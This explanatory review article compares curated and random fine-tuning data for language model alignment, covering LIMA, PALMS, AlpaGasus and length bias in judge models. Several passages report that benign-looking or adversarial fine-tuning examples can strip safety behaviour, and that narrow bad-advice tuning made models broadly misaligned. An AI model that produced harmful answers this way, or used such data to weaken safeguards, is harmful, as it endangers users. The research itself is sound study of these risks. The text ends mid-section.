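# Do Hand-Selected Alignment Fine-Tuning Examples Outperform Random Ones?

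## What is compared when hand-selected and random examples compete

Fine-tuning is the further training that turns a language model from a general predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. The developer supplies example conversations, and usually has far more candidates than the training needs. Experts can pick the ones they judge best, a program can score them, or the developer can choose at random, which takes almost no effort. People in the field commonly assume that expert selection makes a model behave well. The simplest way to check this is to compare the selected examples with a random set of the same size. If the random set does as well, the careful selection added nothing.

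### From raw text to an assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the model's internal weights to make the actual token more likely. An example at this stage is a document, such as a web page, a code file or an academic paper, and nobody labels any part of it as a question or a good answer. Pretraining produces a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet fit for practical use. A base model asked how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt may answer, or it may continue with five more laundry questions, since both are plausible text.

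Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. An example is now a prompt with a response, and the model learns to reproduce the response. For the wine stain, the response might say to blot the cloth, rinse it in cold water and apply salt. A safety example has the same form, and the software runs the same calculation on it. Its prompt might ask how to open a neighbour's door unnoticed, and its response declines. What the model learns about refusing at this stage depends on how many safety examples the set contains and how their writers worded them.

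In preference training, each example has a prompt and two responses, and a person or a judge model (a language model that grades text) marks which response is better. Training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this from the pairs alone, without a separate model to predict the ratings. If two answers about removing a wine stain are both correct and the better one is merely shorter, the pair can teach the model about length but not about removing stains.

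The proportions are lopsided. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data is public at every stage. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Everything after the base model used about 45 billion, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), which is less than one per cent of that. For the version of Olmo 3 that answers directly, *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) counts 2,152,112 supervised examples and 259,922 preference pairs. (A last stage of reinforcement learning follows, in which the model practises on prompts and receives rewards for good answers.)

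One per cent is still too much for anyone to read. A single reader working eight hours a day at one example a minute would need about eighteen working years to get through the supervised set. Strict hand selection, in which people read examples and choose among them, is therefore possible only for small sets. For larger sets, developers use a scoring rule in place of an expert's judgment, and most controlled comparisons with random selection test such a rule.

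### The intuition, and four operations under one name

The argument for hand-selection starts from those proportions. If a model already has its knowledge from pretraining, a few excellent demonstrations might be enough to show it how to behave, and mediocre ones would only dilute them. In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) trace the surge in selection methods to one such result, the 2023 LIMA experiment with a small set of high-quality examples. A second argument is that developers should prefer harder examples because they carry more information. The intuition is even stronger for safety, because an expert can recognise evasive or dangerous answers that random sampling would not screen out.

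"Curation", though, covers at least four different operations, and evidence for one of them is often presented as evidence for another.

A developer first chooses a source of examples. The Olmo 3 team, for instance, added data made specifically for function calling (having the model operate other software) to the supervised set for its direct-answer model. Such choices matter, and they also shape any random subset of the data. Random examples from a well-made source are therefore still curated, so a good result for random selection doesn't justify careless sourcing.

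The developer may then choose examples from within the source. The full collection of candidates is the pool, and the amount of training data allowed is the budget. The chosen examples are compared with a random subset, which is a set of the same size drawn so that every example in the pool has an equal chance of inclusion. Of the four operations, only this one is strictly a comparison with random sampling.

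Writing or rewriting responses is different from selecting them. Olmo 3's reasoning models, for example, were trained on synthetic examples with long chains of thought. A random draw from the pool could not have returned a rewritten answer, so the natural comparison is with the original answer to the same prompt. Diddee and Ippolito point out that some methods presented as selection also add synthetic data, so a gain from such a method might not come from the selection at all.

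Finally, the developer removes bad examples. Some are malformed. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* discarded such records from the Olmo 3 supervised set, which removed nearly a tenth of it and left 1,944,341. Other examples are removed because they could make the model behave badly. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, ranked the conversations in an open dataset by how much each was likely to make a model "evil" and trained on the safest part. In one run they kept only 5 per cent, and removal on that scale is effectively selection. But a developer who deletes two examples in a hundred trains on almost the whole pool, and a random subset of that size would contain nearly the same examples. The question is then whether a few bad examples do disproportionate harm, and the right control is to delete the same number at random.

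### What makes the contest fair

Researchers train two copies of the same starting model with the same recipe, one on examples chosen by the selection method and the other on examples drawn at random. Both sets come from the same pool and fill the same budget. *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (2026) uses a strict version in which only the list of chosen examples differs between runs. The pool, budget, shuffling order, random seed, training schedule and number of passes through the data stay fixed. If the pools or recipes differed, a better data source or learning rate could be mistaken for better selection.

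A reliable comparison needs several runs on each side, because a random subset can be lucky or unlucky and training has its own randomness, for example in the order of the examples. A number called a seed fixes the randomness in training, and researchers repeat the run with different seeds to see how much the results vary. Diddee and Ippolito drew three random subsets for each setting and reported error bars. They also built a harsher control, "strict random", by drawing only from examples that none of the selection methods had selected. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, used five budgets from 500 to 10,000 examples, with three training seeds for each selection method and three draws for the random baseline. They trained one model per draw, so the spread they report for random choice combines variation from the draw with variation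 from training. Separating the two would take several seeds for every draw, which few research groups do.

The last requirement is a test set that played no part in the selection. This matters most for targeted methods, which look for training examples that resemble a small sample of the task, called the query set. Nayak and colleagues kept the query set separate from the test questions, and this made a difference in one experiment, which compared the subsets that two methods had ranked closest to the query set. The method based on gradients (the direction in which an example pushes the model's weights) fitted the query set much better, but the method based on ordinary text similarity scored higher on four of the five tests.

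### Equal counts, unequal tokens

Two sets of 100 examples can contain very different amounts of text. *Market-Driven Subset Selection for Budgeted Training* (2025) notes that a single dataset can mix dialogues of 50 tokens with conversations of more than 1,000. Suppose a pool holds 800 examples of 50 tokens and 200 of 1,000. A random sample of 100 would contain about 80 short examples and 20 long ones, or about 24,000 tokens. If someone who prefers thorough answers selected 20 short examples and 80 long ones by hand, that set would contain 81,000 tokens.

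| Invented case | Short | Long | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 100 examples | 80 | 20 | 24,000 |
| Editor, 100 examples | 20 | 80 | 81,000 |
| Editor, held to about the random total | 6 | 24 | 24,300 |

When both sets have the same number of examples, the editor's model trains on more than three times as much text. If it performs better, the extra text alone may explain the result, rather than the editor's judgement.

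Real comparisons have gaps this large. In *DeGMatch*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) compared several methods, each of which chose 10,000 worked mathematics solutions from the same pool. The subsets ranged from 34.9 million to 142.3 million tokens, and the random subset had 60.3 million. Choosing the longest solutions beat random choice, with an average of 58.73 against 55.03 over eight tests, but used more than twice as many tokens.

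They also ran a check that shows how much the choice of control matters. At 3,000 examples, their method averaged 34.83 on three years of a competition exam and plain random choice averaged 30.00, but the random subset had only half as many tokens. So they drew another random subset from candidates already filtered for relevance to the exam, and matched it to the selected set on length. It scored 33.70. A crude relevance filter and longer examples could therefore account for about three quarters of the apparent advantage. The remaining 1.13 points are a fairer estimate of what the elaborate ranking contributed, though they rest on a single matched draw.

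In the invented case, counting in tokens leaves the editor with only 30 examples against 100, and therefore far fewer distinct prompts. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) also notes that training software can either sum the error over tokens or average it, which changes how much a long example influences the model. Lee and colleagues argue for reporting both the token and example counts, which seems the least bad option.

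### Two kinds of outcome

Even in a fair comparison, what a win means depends on what the test measured. Some tests measure ability, such as whether the model follows instructions, solves problems, or writes answers that a judge model prefers. Others measure conduct, with metrics such as the refusal rate, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests the model complies with), and the misalignment rate (the share of responses or actions that count as misaligned under a study's own criteria).

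Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, measured both kinds at once. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on subsets of a mixed pool of roughly 300,000 examples, matched the subsets by tokens and ran three seeds. Their selection methods re-score the candidates as training goes on. The loss-based one keeps examples that the current model predicts badly, and the quality-based one keeps those that score well for things like clarity and completeness. With a tenth of the pool's tokens, the results were these:

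| Selection | Task score | Refuses harmful requests (%) | Refuses harmless requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2 | 9.6 |
| Loss-based | 70.8 | 76.9 | 11.3 |
| Quality-based | 71.6 | 85.1 | 14.4 |

Both selection methods beat random choice on the task score by similar margins. On harmful requests, the quality-based model did better than the random one, while the other model did worse. The quality-based model also refused more harmless requests, so whether it behaves better than the random one overall depends on how much a developer minds needless refusals.

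A short derivation in the same paper explains how this can happen. Imagine a single small training step of size η. Write *g*(selected) and *g*(random) for the average gradients of the two subsets, and *J* for the table of numbers that converts a small change in the weights into changes in each behaviour. The difference in behaviour between the two models is then approximately

−η *J* ( *g*(selected) − *g*(random) ).

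A benchmark score measures only one effect of fine-tuning. Two subsets with the same score can still push other behaviors, such as refusal or flattery, in opposite directions. Real training takes many steps, so this shows only that such a divergence is possible. Experiments have to measure how large it is.

The frequency of refusal-type wording in a subset did not reliably predict whether the model trained on it would refuse more or less. Such wording was 1.47 times as common in the quality-based subset as in the pool, and that subset's model refused more. But it was also 1.25 times as common in the loss-based subset, whose model refused less. This may be partly because the label covered partial compliance as well as flat refusal.

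Even without data selection, fine-tuning can improve a model's ability while making its conduct worse. When Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on the full set of open conversations, its score for multi-turn instruction following rose from 38 to 67. But a judge model's "evil" rating of its answers also rose, from about 0.5 to 2.3, which is still low in absolute terms.

A model's behavior can depend heavily on which examples it is fine-tuned on, even when all of them look harmless. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites a case in which fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful ones, made a model much more vulnerable to attack than fine-tuning on 100 random examples. The attack success rate rose above 70 per cent with the chosen examples, compared with 13 per cent with the random ones.

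Much of the best-controlled evidence for random subsets concerns only ability. Diddee and Ippolito note that their comparison leaves out alignment objectives, among other things. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) tested random subsets of 1 to 75 per cent of the pool and measured accuracy on question answering, reasoning and code. A model trained on hand-selected examples and one trained on random examples could score the same on those tests and still differ greatly in what they refuse to do.

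## Small instruction sets written and chosen by hand

In the LIMA experiment of May 2023, a team mostly from Meta fine-tuned a base model, the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, on exactly 1,000 examples. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), short for "less is more for alignment", reported that people often liked the model's answers at least as much as those of commercial chatbots whose developers had used far more data. The name now also refers to the dataset and the model. A 2026 textbook, *Deep Learning for Physicists*, explains the result by comparing the model to a student who learns more from a few good examples than from days spent on poor materials.

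### How the thousand examples came together

Zhou and colleagues describe the set as carefully curated, but they curated it mostly by choosing sources and designing filters, and did fairly little reading of candidates to pick the best.

| Source | Examples | How the team obtained them | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | Top-voted answers, automatic filters | 523 |
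| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | Top-voted answers, automatic filters | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | Sampled a category, then an article | 1,811 |
| Reddit, creative writing | 150 | Picked by hand from popular posts | 274 |
| Natural Instructions (existing tasks) | 50 | One random example from each of 50 tasks | 92 |
| The authors | 200 | Written by hand | 334 |

The researchers sampled from across Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, so that the biggest sites would not dominate. They took the highest-scoring questions and kept the top answer to each if it had a score of at least 10. A program then removed answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, were written in the first person, or referred to other answers. On Reddit, joke replies often outrank serious ones, so the researchers read through posts and chose 150 stories and poems themselves.

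Strict hand selection therefore supplied 150 of the 1,000 examples. The authors wrote another 200 themselves, aiming for a uniform tone and usually acknowledging the question before answering it, because early trials suggested that a consistent format helped. Based on the averages in the table, these 200 examples made up about a tenth of the training text by token count, and wikiHow articles made up nearly half.

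### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues built the set to test their superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment, their term for all later training, teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

The hypothesis supports hand selection less than people tend to assume. If fine-tuning mainly teaches a format, almost any thousand examples in that format should teach it, and it isn't obvious why an expert would need to choose them.

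The team asked crowd workers to compare LIMA's answers to 300 test prompts with those of other models. The workers preferred LIMA's answer or called a tie in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4, 46 per cent with Anthropic's Claude, 58 per cent with Google's Bard and 65 per cent with DaVinci003, an earlier OpenAI model. The team also graded 50 answers itself, rating 25 as excellent, 19 as passes and 6 as failures. This was a very good result in 2023 for a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples without preference training, although the workers favoured GPT-4 and Claude more often than not.

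### The control that LIMA lacked

These comparisons don't show whether selecting examples by hand helped. The commercial models differed from LIMA in pretraining, size and tuning methods, so the choice of examples is one of many possible causes of the results. The closest comparison was with Alpaca 65B, which the team trained from the same base model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. LIMA's answers were preferred more often, but the two training sets came from different sources.

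Zhou and colleagues did not report a direct test of hand selection, which would have trained the same base model on 1,000 random examples from the same forums. They found that the usual automatic measure of fit did not track answer quality, so they picked the final version of LIMA by judging answers to 50 development prompts. Human judgement therefore shaped both the training examples and the choice of final model, and a fair comparison would have needed to pick the final version of the random-example model in the same way.

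One smaller experiment comes closer to comparing selected examples with random ones. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones, which are roughly a random subset. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of each model's answers from 1 to 6, and the model trained on filtered examples scored about 0.5 points higher.

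That gain over near-random choice is real, but its cause is unclear. The filter removed short answers along with bad ones, and the grading scale favoured length. A grade of 4 required detail and additional information, and the description of a 6 mentioned headings, bullet points and numbered lists. A model that had learned to write long, well-organised answers would have scored higher even if the substance was no better. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues later found, in *Long Is More for Alignment*, that training on the 1,000 longest responses from standard datasets can beat training on LIMA's manually curated examples, according to judge models.

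The same series of experiments contains some evidence in favour of random choice. When the team enlarged the filtered Stack Exchange set up to sixteenfold, the scores ChatGPT gave the model's answers stayed flat, so a modest filtered sample did about as well as a very large one. To improve on that sample, an expert would have had to find something that thousands of additional filtered answers did not supply.

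### Adding a kind of example that was missing

LIMA's most impressive result with few examples comes from a different comparison, which tested the effect of adding multi-turn dialogues to the training set. The model trained on the original 1,000 examples, all single-turn, failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten live test chats. The researchers then added 30 dialogues, ten they wrote themselves and twenty they adapted from Stack Exchange comment threads, and retrained from the base model. Failures fell to 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2 to 76.1 per cent.

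The team saw something similar with formatting. The model had trouble with requests for a specified structure, such as a summary in bullet points. After they added six examples with structural constraints, it could write a marketing plan with every section the user had asked for, although no training example was a marketing plan. The evidence is a handful of sample outputs, with no score.

Both cases compare having a kind of example with lacking it. They show that 30 dialogues are far better than none. To test whether those dialogues were well chosen, the team would have had to compare them with 30 drawn at random from a pool of dialogues. The chance that random selection would have left out all dialogues depends on how common they are in the pool. If one example in a hundred is a dialogue, a random draw of 1,000 has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of containing none (0.99 to the power of 1,000).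 If one in a thousand is, the chance is 37 per cent. So experts are most useful for noticing when a set needs a kind of example that is rare or absent.

LIMA's training set includes 13 hand-written examples in which the assistant partly or fully declines a request and explains why. LIMA reports that 80 per cent of the model's responses to 30 sensitive prompts were safe. That includes 6 of the 10 responses to prompts with malicious intent, which leaves 18 of the other 20. The model tended to fail when the intent was implicit. When one user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to stop it barking, the model recommended an antihistamine and began explaining how to give it. LIMA doesn't compare this model with one trained without the 13 refusals, so the experiment can't show whether they made the model safer, or by how much. Later work on adding safety examples does vary their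 number.

Two years earlier, OpenAI had tried an even smaller hand-made set aimed at the model's conduct. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, first wrote down the positions a model should take on eight sensitive topics, such as opposing violence and treating beauty as subjective. They then assembled 80 questions, and a professional writer wrote the answers. Seventy questions covered broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing, and ten addressed topics on which the model had initially done badly. OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) gives the size of the whole set as about 120 kilobytes.

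The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models of eight sizes on this dataset and asked each one 40 sensitive questions, 34 of which had no close counterpart in the training set. Human raters scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the intended positions. The average score rose from 3.04 to 4.23 on relationships and from 2.38 to 3.58 on politics, but only from 3.26 to 3.47 on terrorism. The effect was largest in the biggest models, and most of the largest model's scores on ability tests stayed within a percentage point of the original model's.

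PALMS had a control, which was unusual for such work at the time. Solaiman and Dennison trained a second set of models on 100 snippets from books and Wikipedia, matched to the main set on length. An automatic classifier rated these models' answers as less toxic than the base model's but more toxic than those of the models trained on the 80 answers. Training on clean prose alone therefore accounted for part of the reduction in toxicity. But the control differed from the main set in format, subject and moral stance. Its snippets were not answers to questions, and one was a news sentence about the demand for bird's nest soup in Hong Kong. The control was also not a random subset of a common pool. The effect of the values would have been much clearer if the same writer had answered the same questions without guidance on what position to take.

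According to the PALMS appendix, one of the researchers first wrote the examples herself. The resulting model's output was poor and seemed more biased, and the team then hired the professional. Nobody measured the difference properly, but the experience suggests that expertise in a model's intended values doesn't guarantee good training examples.

### A random thousand from another source

Within months of LIMA's publication, *LIMIT* (Jha, Havens and colleagues, 2023) added random subsets to the debate. The researchers fine-tuned two open base models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on the LIMA set, two large instruction sets of 56,000 to 59,000 examples, and random subsets of those large sets. They measured ability with 34 benchmarks covering areas such as factual knowledge and reading comprehension.

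On these tests, the smaller model performed as well on average with 5,000 random examples as with the full set, and the larger model needed only 1,000. The models trained on LIMA did worse than those trained on random examples or the full set, especially on reading comprehension, which one of the large sets covered heavily.

The ranking reversed when GPT-4 judged the answers to LIMA's 300 test prompts. It rated the LIMA-trained 30-billion-parameter model above the one trained on 1,000 random examples 79.5 per cent of the time, and above the one trained on the full set of 56,200 examples 60.7 per cent of the time. The smaller models showed the same pattern with narrower margins.

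The 79.5 per cent does not isolate the effect of hand selection, because the two sets of 1,000 examples came from different pools. The large sets mostly held short answers to trivia-like questions, while LIMA held answers of several paragraphs, so the LIMA-trained model wrote longer answers with more bullet points. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may simply prefer wordier answers, but they did not compare lengths. They also trained only one model on each dataset, so they could not measure how much results vary between training runs. Their benchmark result is more useful here, because the random subsets were drawn from the full sets they were compared with. The study did not have experts pick from the same pool, but since a random subset already matched the full set, the experts' picks would have had to beat the full set to show any benefit.

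Mixing the two kinds of data worked well. The smaller model, trained on 5,000 random examples plus the LIMA set, nearly matched the full-data model on benchmarks, and GPT-4 preferred it to the LIMA-only model 65.1 per cent of the time. The larger model trained on mixed data also did well on benchmarks but won only 46.7 per cent of its comparisons with the LIMA-only model.

A judge can prefer the answers of a less accurate model. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on LIMA and another on 1,000 school maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 per cent of the problems in the maths test and the other copy solved 46.5 per cent. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's in 84.4 per cent of cases. On questions that require several linked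 facts, GPT-4o did prefer the more accurate model. Still, the maths result is reason enough to distrust claims about selection that rest on a judge's preference alone.

### How the hypothesis stands now

The superficial alignment hypothesis remains popular. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls it a dominant perspective, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) extends it to reasoning, where a model matched OpenAI's o1-preview after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. However, the hypothesis is loosely worded, and test results have varied depending on which part of it was tested.

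Raghavendra and colleagues took it to mean that a small number of examples should exhaust what fine-tuning can do. They found this to be true of style. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, which fits the PALMS researchers' observation that punctuation and answer length settled at around 60. Accuracy kept climbing, roughly in line with a power law

*P* ∝ *D*^(1/*b*),

where *P* is the score, *D* the number of examples and *b* a constant for the model and task. Under such a law every doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor, so there is no early plateau (although accuracy obviously can't go above 100 per cent). They concluded that the hypothesis is at best an over-simplification.

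*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, the newest of the tests, replaces the loose wording with a definition. The paper asks for the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the pretrained model:

*C*(*T*<sub>δ</sub> | θ) = min { length(*P*) : score(*P* with θ) ≥ δ }.

Here *T* is the task, δ the target score, θ the model's weights and *P* a program, which can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. The hypothesis is then that this length is small for many hard tasks. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, was enough to reach 72.2 per cent on the school maths test. One of 151 kilobytes reached 78.4 per cent, and much longer programs barely improved on that. A good score therefore takes little information, though the last few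 points may need far more. This helps reconcile the hypothesis with the power law.

The definition counts the length of the finished program but not the effort of finding it, which limits what it shows about hand selection. A few kilobytes can adapt a model, but that doesn't mean a few random kilobytes will. Experts could in principle help find the program, but the experiments did not test whether they do. The tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following, and the paper uses "adapted" where others would use "aligned", to avoid confusion with work on safety.

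The most informative test for safety examines where alignment changes the model. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) kept the body of a Llama 2 base model fixed and changed only its output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token. They added a correction Δ*W* to the output layer *W*, so that the scores became (*W* + Δ*W*) *f*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is the internal state, and adjusted Δ*W* to match the finished chat model's predictions as closely as possible. They compared this with a model fine-tuned on LIMA and with one given only a prompt containing a few examples, a method from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*.

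| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Harmful answers (%) | Maths correct (%) | True and informative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66 | 3.7 | 34 |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA | 84 | 5.8 | 42 |
| Prompt with examples | 7 | 4.9 | 41 |
| New output layer only | 0 | 14.0 | 66 |
| Finished chat model | 0 | 23.0 | 68 |

The new output layer reproduced all of the measured safety gain but only about half of the gain in maths. Safe conduct is superficial in the sense that a shallow change is enough to produce it. But Δ*W* came from imitating a chat model that had already been extensively tuned, so the result doesn't show that a few examples would have been enough to create the behaviour.

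The LIMA row suggests that a set admired for its helpful answers may not make a model safer. After training on LIMA, the best-known hand-curated set, the model gave more harmful answers than before, although at 13 billion parameters the rate rose only from 80 to 82 per cent. Harmful answers probably increased because LIMA taught the model to answer questions helpfully, and its 13 refusals were too few to offset that. Zhou and colleagues found 80 per cent safe responses, but they used a much larger model and a milder mix of prompts, so the two findings don't strictly conflict. Chen and colleagues did not train on a random set of the same size, which might have done just as badly.

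Shallow changes are also easy to undo. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reviews evidence that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a response and that as few as ten adversarial examples can remove it. Starting from a better-aligned pretrained model doesn't appear to prevent this kind of damage. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), four models with different pretraining data began with different rates of misalignment, some much lower than others, but all four became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on narrow bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports.

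## Ranking examples by quality, difficulty or length

LIMA's success prompted a search for a cheaper way to choose examples than having experts read them. Instead, a program scores every example in a pool, and the developer trains on the highest-scoring ones. Some scores are a judge model's rating of the response, others measure how hard the response is for the model to predict, and the simplest is the response's length. All of these scores are meant to find good examples, but they also favour certain subjects, formats and lengths.

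### What each score picks out

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, used ChatGPT to grade the 52,002 machine-written examples in Alpaca. Each prompt contained an instruction and its response and asked for an accuracy grade from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 examples graded 4.5 or higher, about 18 per cent of the pool.

The filter kept a smaller share of some subjects than of others. It kept 85 of the pool's 718 programming examples, when the overall rate would have left about 127, and the resulting model showed no advantage in coding. The grades are also coarse, because ChatGPT gave them in half points. All 9,229 examples that passed scored either 4.5 or 5, so a developer who wants the best 1,000 has to break ties some other way. Chen and colleagues drew their smaller sets at random from the 9,229.

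Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, had the model score its own training data. Their measure, instruction-following difficulty (IFD), uses the loss, a number for how badly a model predicts a text. For a response *A* of *N* tokens to an instruction *Q*, the loss is

*L*(*A* | *Q*) = −(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(*a*<sub>i</sub> | *Q*, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>i−1</sub>),

where *a*<sub>i</sub> is the *i*-th token of the response. Leaving out the instruction gives *L*(*A*), the loss on the response alone. The score is the ratio of the two:

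IFD(*Q*, *A*) = *L*(*A* | *Q*) / *L*(*A*).

A ratio near 0 means the instruction makes the response easy to predict, so the model can already follow the instruction. A ratio near 1 means the instruction hardly helps the model predict the response, and Li and colleagues consider these examples the most useful for training. They discard examples with a ratio above 1 because the instruction and response probably don't match. Before scoring, they train the model briefly on 1,000 varied examples to give it a basic ability to follow instructions.

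One Alpaca example asks which emotion a tweet about being frustrated expresses, and the response is "Frustration". The loss on the response is 6.593 without the instruction and 0.601 with it. Dividing the second loss by the first gives a ratio of 0.09, so the example ranks low. Another example asks for a brief description of the coronavirus. Its loss is 0.761 without the instruction and 0.696 with it, so the ratio is 0.91 and the example ranks high.

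In Alpaca, this score largely separated types of task. The top 5 per cent was full of requests to write stories, generate lists and explain concepts, and the bottom 5 per cent of requests to rewrite or edit a sentence. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that the score favoured very short instructions in another pool, where those it selected averaged only 42 tokens. They attribute this to the effect of text length on the loss. Another likely reason is that a short instruction contains little information about the response, so it can't reduce the loss much however well the model follows it.

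The definition of IFD also varies between papers, so two studies that both use "IFD" can select different examples. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) divides perplexities instead of losses. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so this version depends on the difference between the two losses rather than their ratio. The coronavirus example scores 0.91 by losses and 0.94 by perplexities. An imaginary response whose loss falls from 6.0 to 5.7 when the instruction is added scores 0.95 by losses but 0.74 by perplexities, so it ranks above the coronavirus example by the first version and below it by the second.

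Selection by cross-entropy uses only the numerator of the ratio and keeps the responses that the model predicts worst. Xia and colleagues' formula sums the loss over all tokens, so long responses almost always score highly, and their selection contained simple instructions with very long responses. *DeGMatch* averages over tokens instead, which removes that advantage. With either version, a wrong or garbled response is also hard to predict, so a high loss can indicate a bad example as easily as a useful one.

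Ranking by response length needs no model. Shen (2024) reports in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning* that four verbs (write, generate, create and compose) accounted for 70 per cent of the instructions in the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples. Ranking by length selects largely different examples from ranking by judged quality. Zhao and colleagues found that the AlpaGasus judge gave most of Alpaca's 1,000 longest examples a grade of only 3.5, well below the cut-off.

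### Early gains over random subsets

The first results favoured selection. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned some LLaMA models on their 9,229 filtered examples and others on the same number drawn at random. GPT-4 preferred the answers of the models trained on filtered data, which also did better on all four benchmarks at both model sizes. But the benchmark margins were small. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they ranged from 0.15 points on reading comprehension to 1.87 on hard reasoning tasks, and the 0.61-point programming gain amounts to one more solved problem out of 164. The comparison used only one random subset, and another might have closed some of these gaps.

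Li and colleagues had three people compare two models' answers to 100 instructions. One model had trained on the 5 per cent of Alpaca with the highest IFD and the other on a random 5 per cent. By majority vote, the IFD model won 58 comparisons, tied 23 and lost 19. It averaged 52.06 over four benchmarks, against 50.61 for the random model. A model trained on the 5 per cent with the highest plain loss did worse than the random model, averaging 47.51, so dividing by the loss on the response alone mattered.

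In 2024, Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Alpaca's 1,000 longest examples. GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of a LIMA-trained model in 46.3 per cent of comparisons and the LIMA model's in 28.3 per cent. The longest examples also beat the 1,000 with the highest AlpaGasus grades. Both results compare one selection method with another, and the random control is in an appendix. Shen made random selection one of the main comparisons. The table gives his results as 1 plus the share of comparisons won minus the share lost, so a score of 1 is a draw with the random subset.

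| Pool and budget | Judge's grade against random | Longest against random |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 1,000 | 1.10 | 1.46 |
| Alpaca, 9,000 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| WizardLM, 4,200 | 1.09 | 1.14 |
| Dolly, 1,000 | 0.98 | 1.28 |
| Dolly, 3,000 | 1.16 | 1.25 |

Selecting examples by length worked best in every comparison. Selecting them by the judge's grade gave smaller gains, and did slightly worse than random choice when picking 1,000 examples from Dolly, a pool written by employees of the software company Databricks.

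### How a preference for long answers inflates a gain

Nearly all the figures in that table could be too high for the same reason. Models trained on long responses write long answers, and judge models tend to rate long answers higher. Suppose two models are equally good but one writes longer answers, and in 60 per cent of comparisons their answers are about equally useful. If the judge picks the longer answer in three-quarters of those cases and splits the other 40 per cent evenly, the model with longer answers wins 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 65 per cent of the time. Length bias alone would then give it a score of 1.30 on Shen's scale, about what length selection scored on Dolly.

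Both papers addressed the risk that the judge favoured longer answers. Shen read 50 answers from the length-trained model that GPT-4 had preferred to those of a model trained on all of Alpaca. In 33 cases both answers met the request about equally well and the winner was more detailed. Shen thought the detail made those answers more helpful and counted only 4 of the 50 as mistakes by the judge. He also told GPT-4 to ignore length, and its verdicts agreed with the earlier ones 94 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence against a length bias, since a judge can keep favouring length after being told not to.

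Zhao and colleagues also controlled for answer length. In one test they stopped the rival models from ending an answer before 150 tokens. The length-trained model still won, but forcing a model to continue after it has finished probably makes its answer worse. A better test used prompts to bring two models' answers to similar lengths, such as 197 and 184 tokens, and the length-trained model won again. People told to disregard length preferred it to the model trained on all of Alpaca in 71 per cent of 425 judgments.

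Benchmarks with fixed answers don't need a judge. In Shen's experiments on Alpaca, training on random examples gave an average score of 47.90 across seven such benchmarks, compared with 48.11 for the examples with the highest grades and 49.90 for the longest. Selecting by length therefore had a 2-point advantage over random selection, while the advantage of selecting by the judge's grades nearly disappeared.

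Part of the explanation may be that Alpaca's responses are unusually short. LIMA's responses are on average more than twice as long as even the thousand longest in Alpaca. Choosing the longest examples corrected this weakness, but it may not help in a pool that already has plenty of long responses.

### Six methods against five random draws

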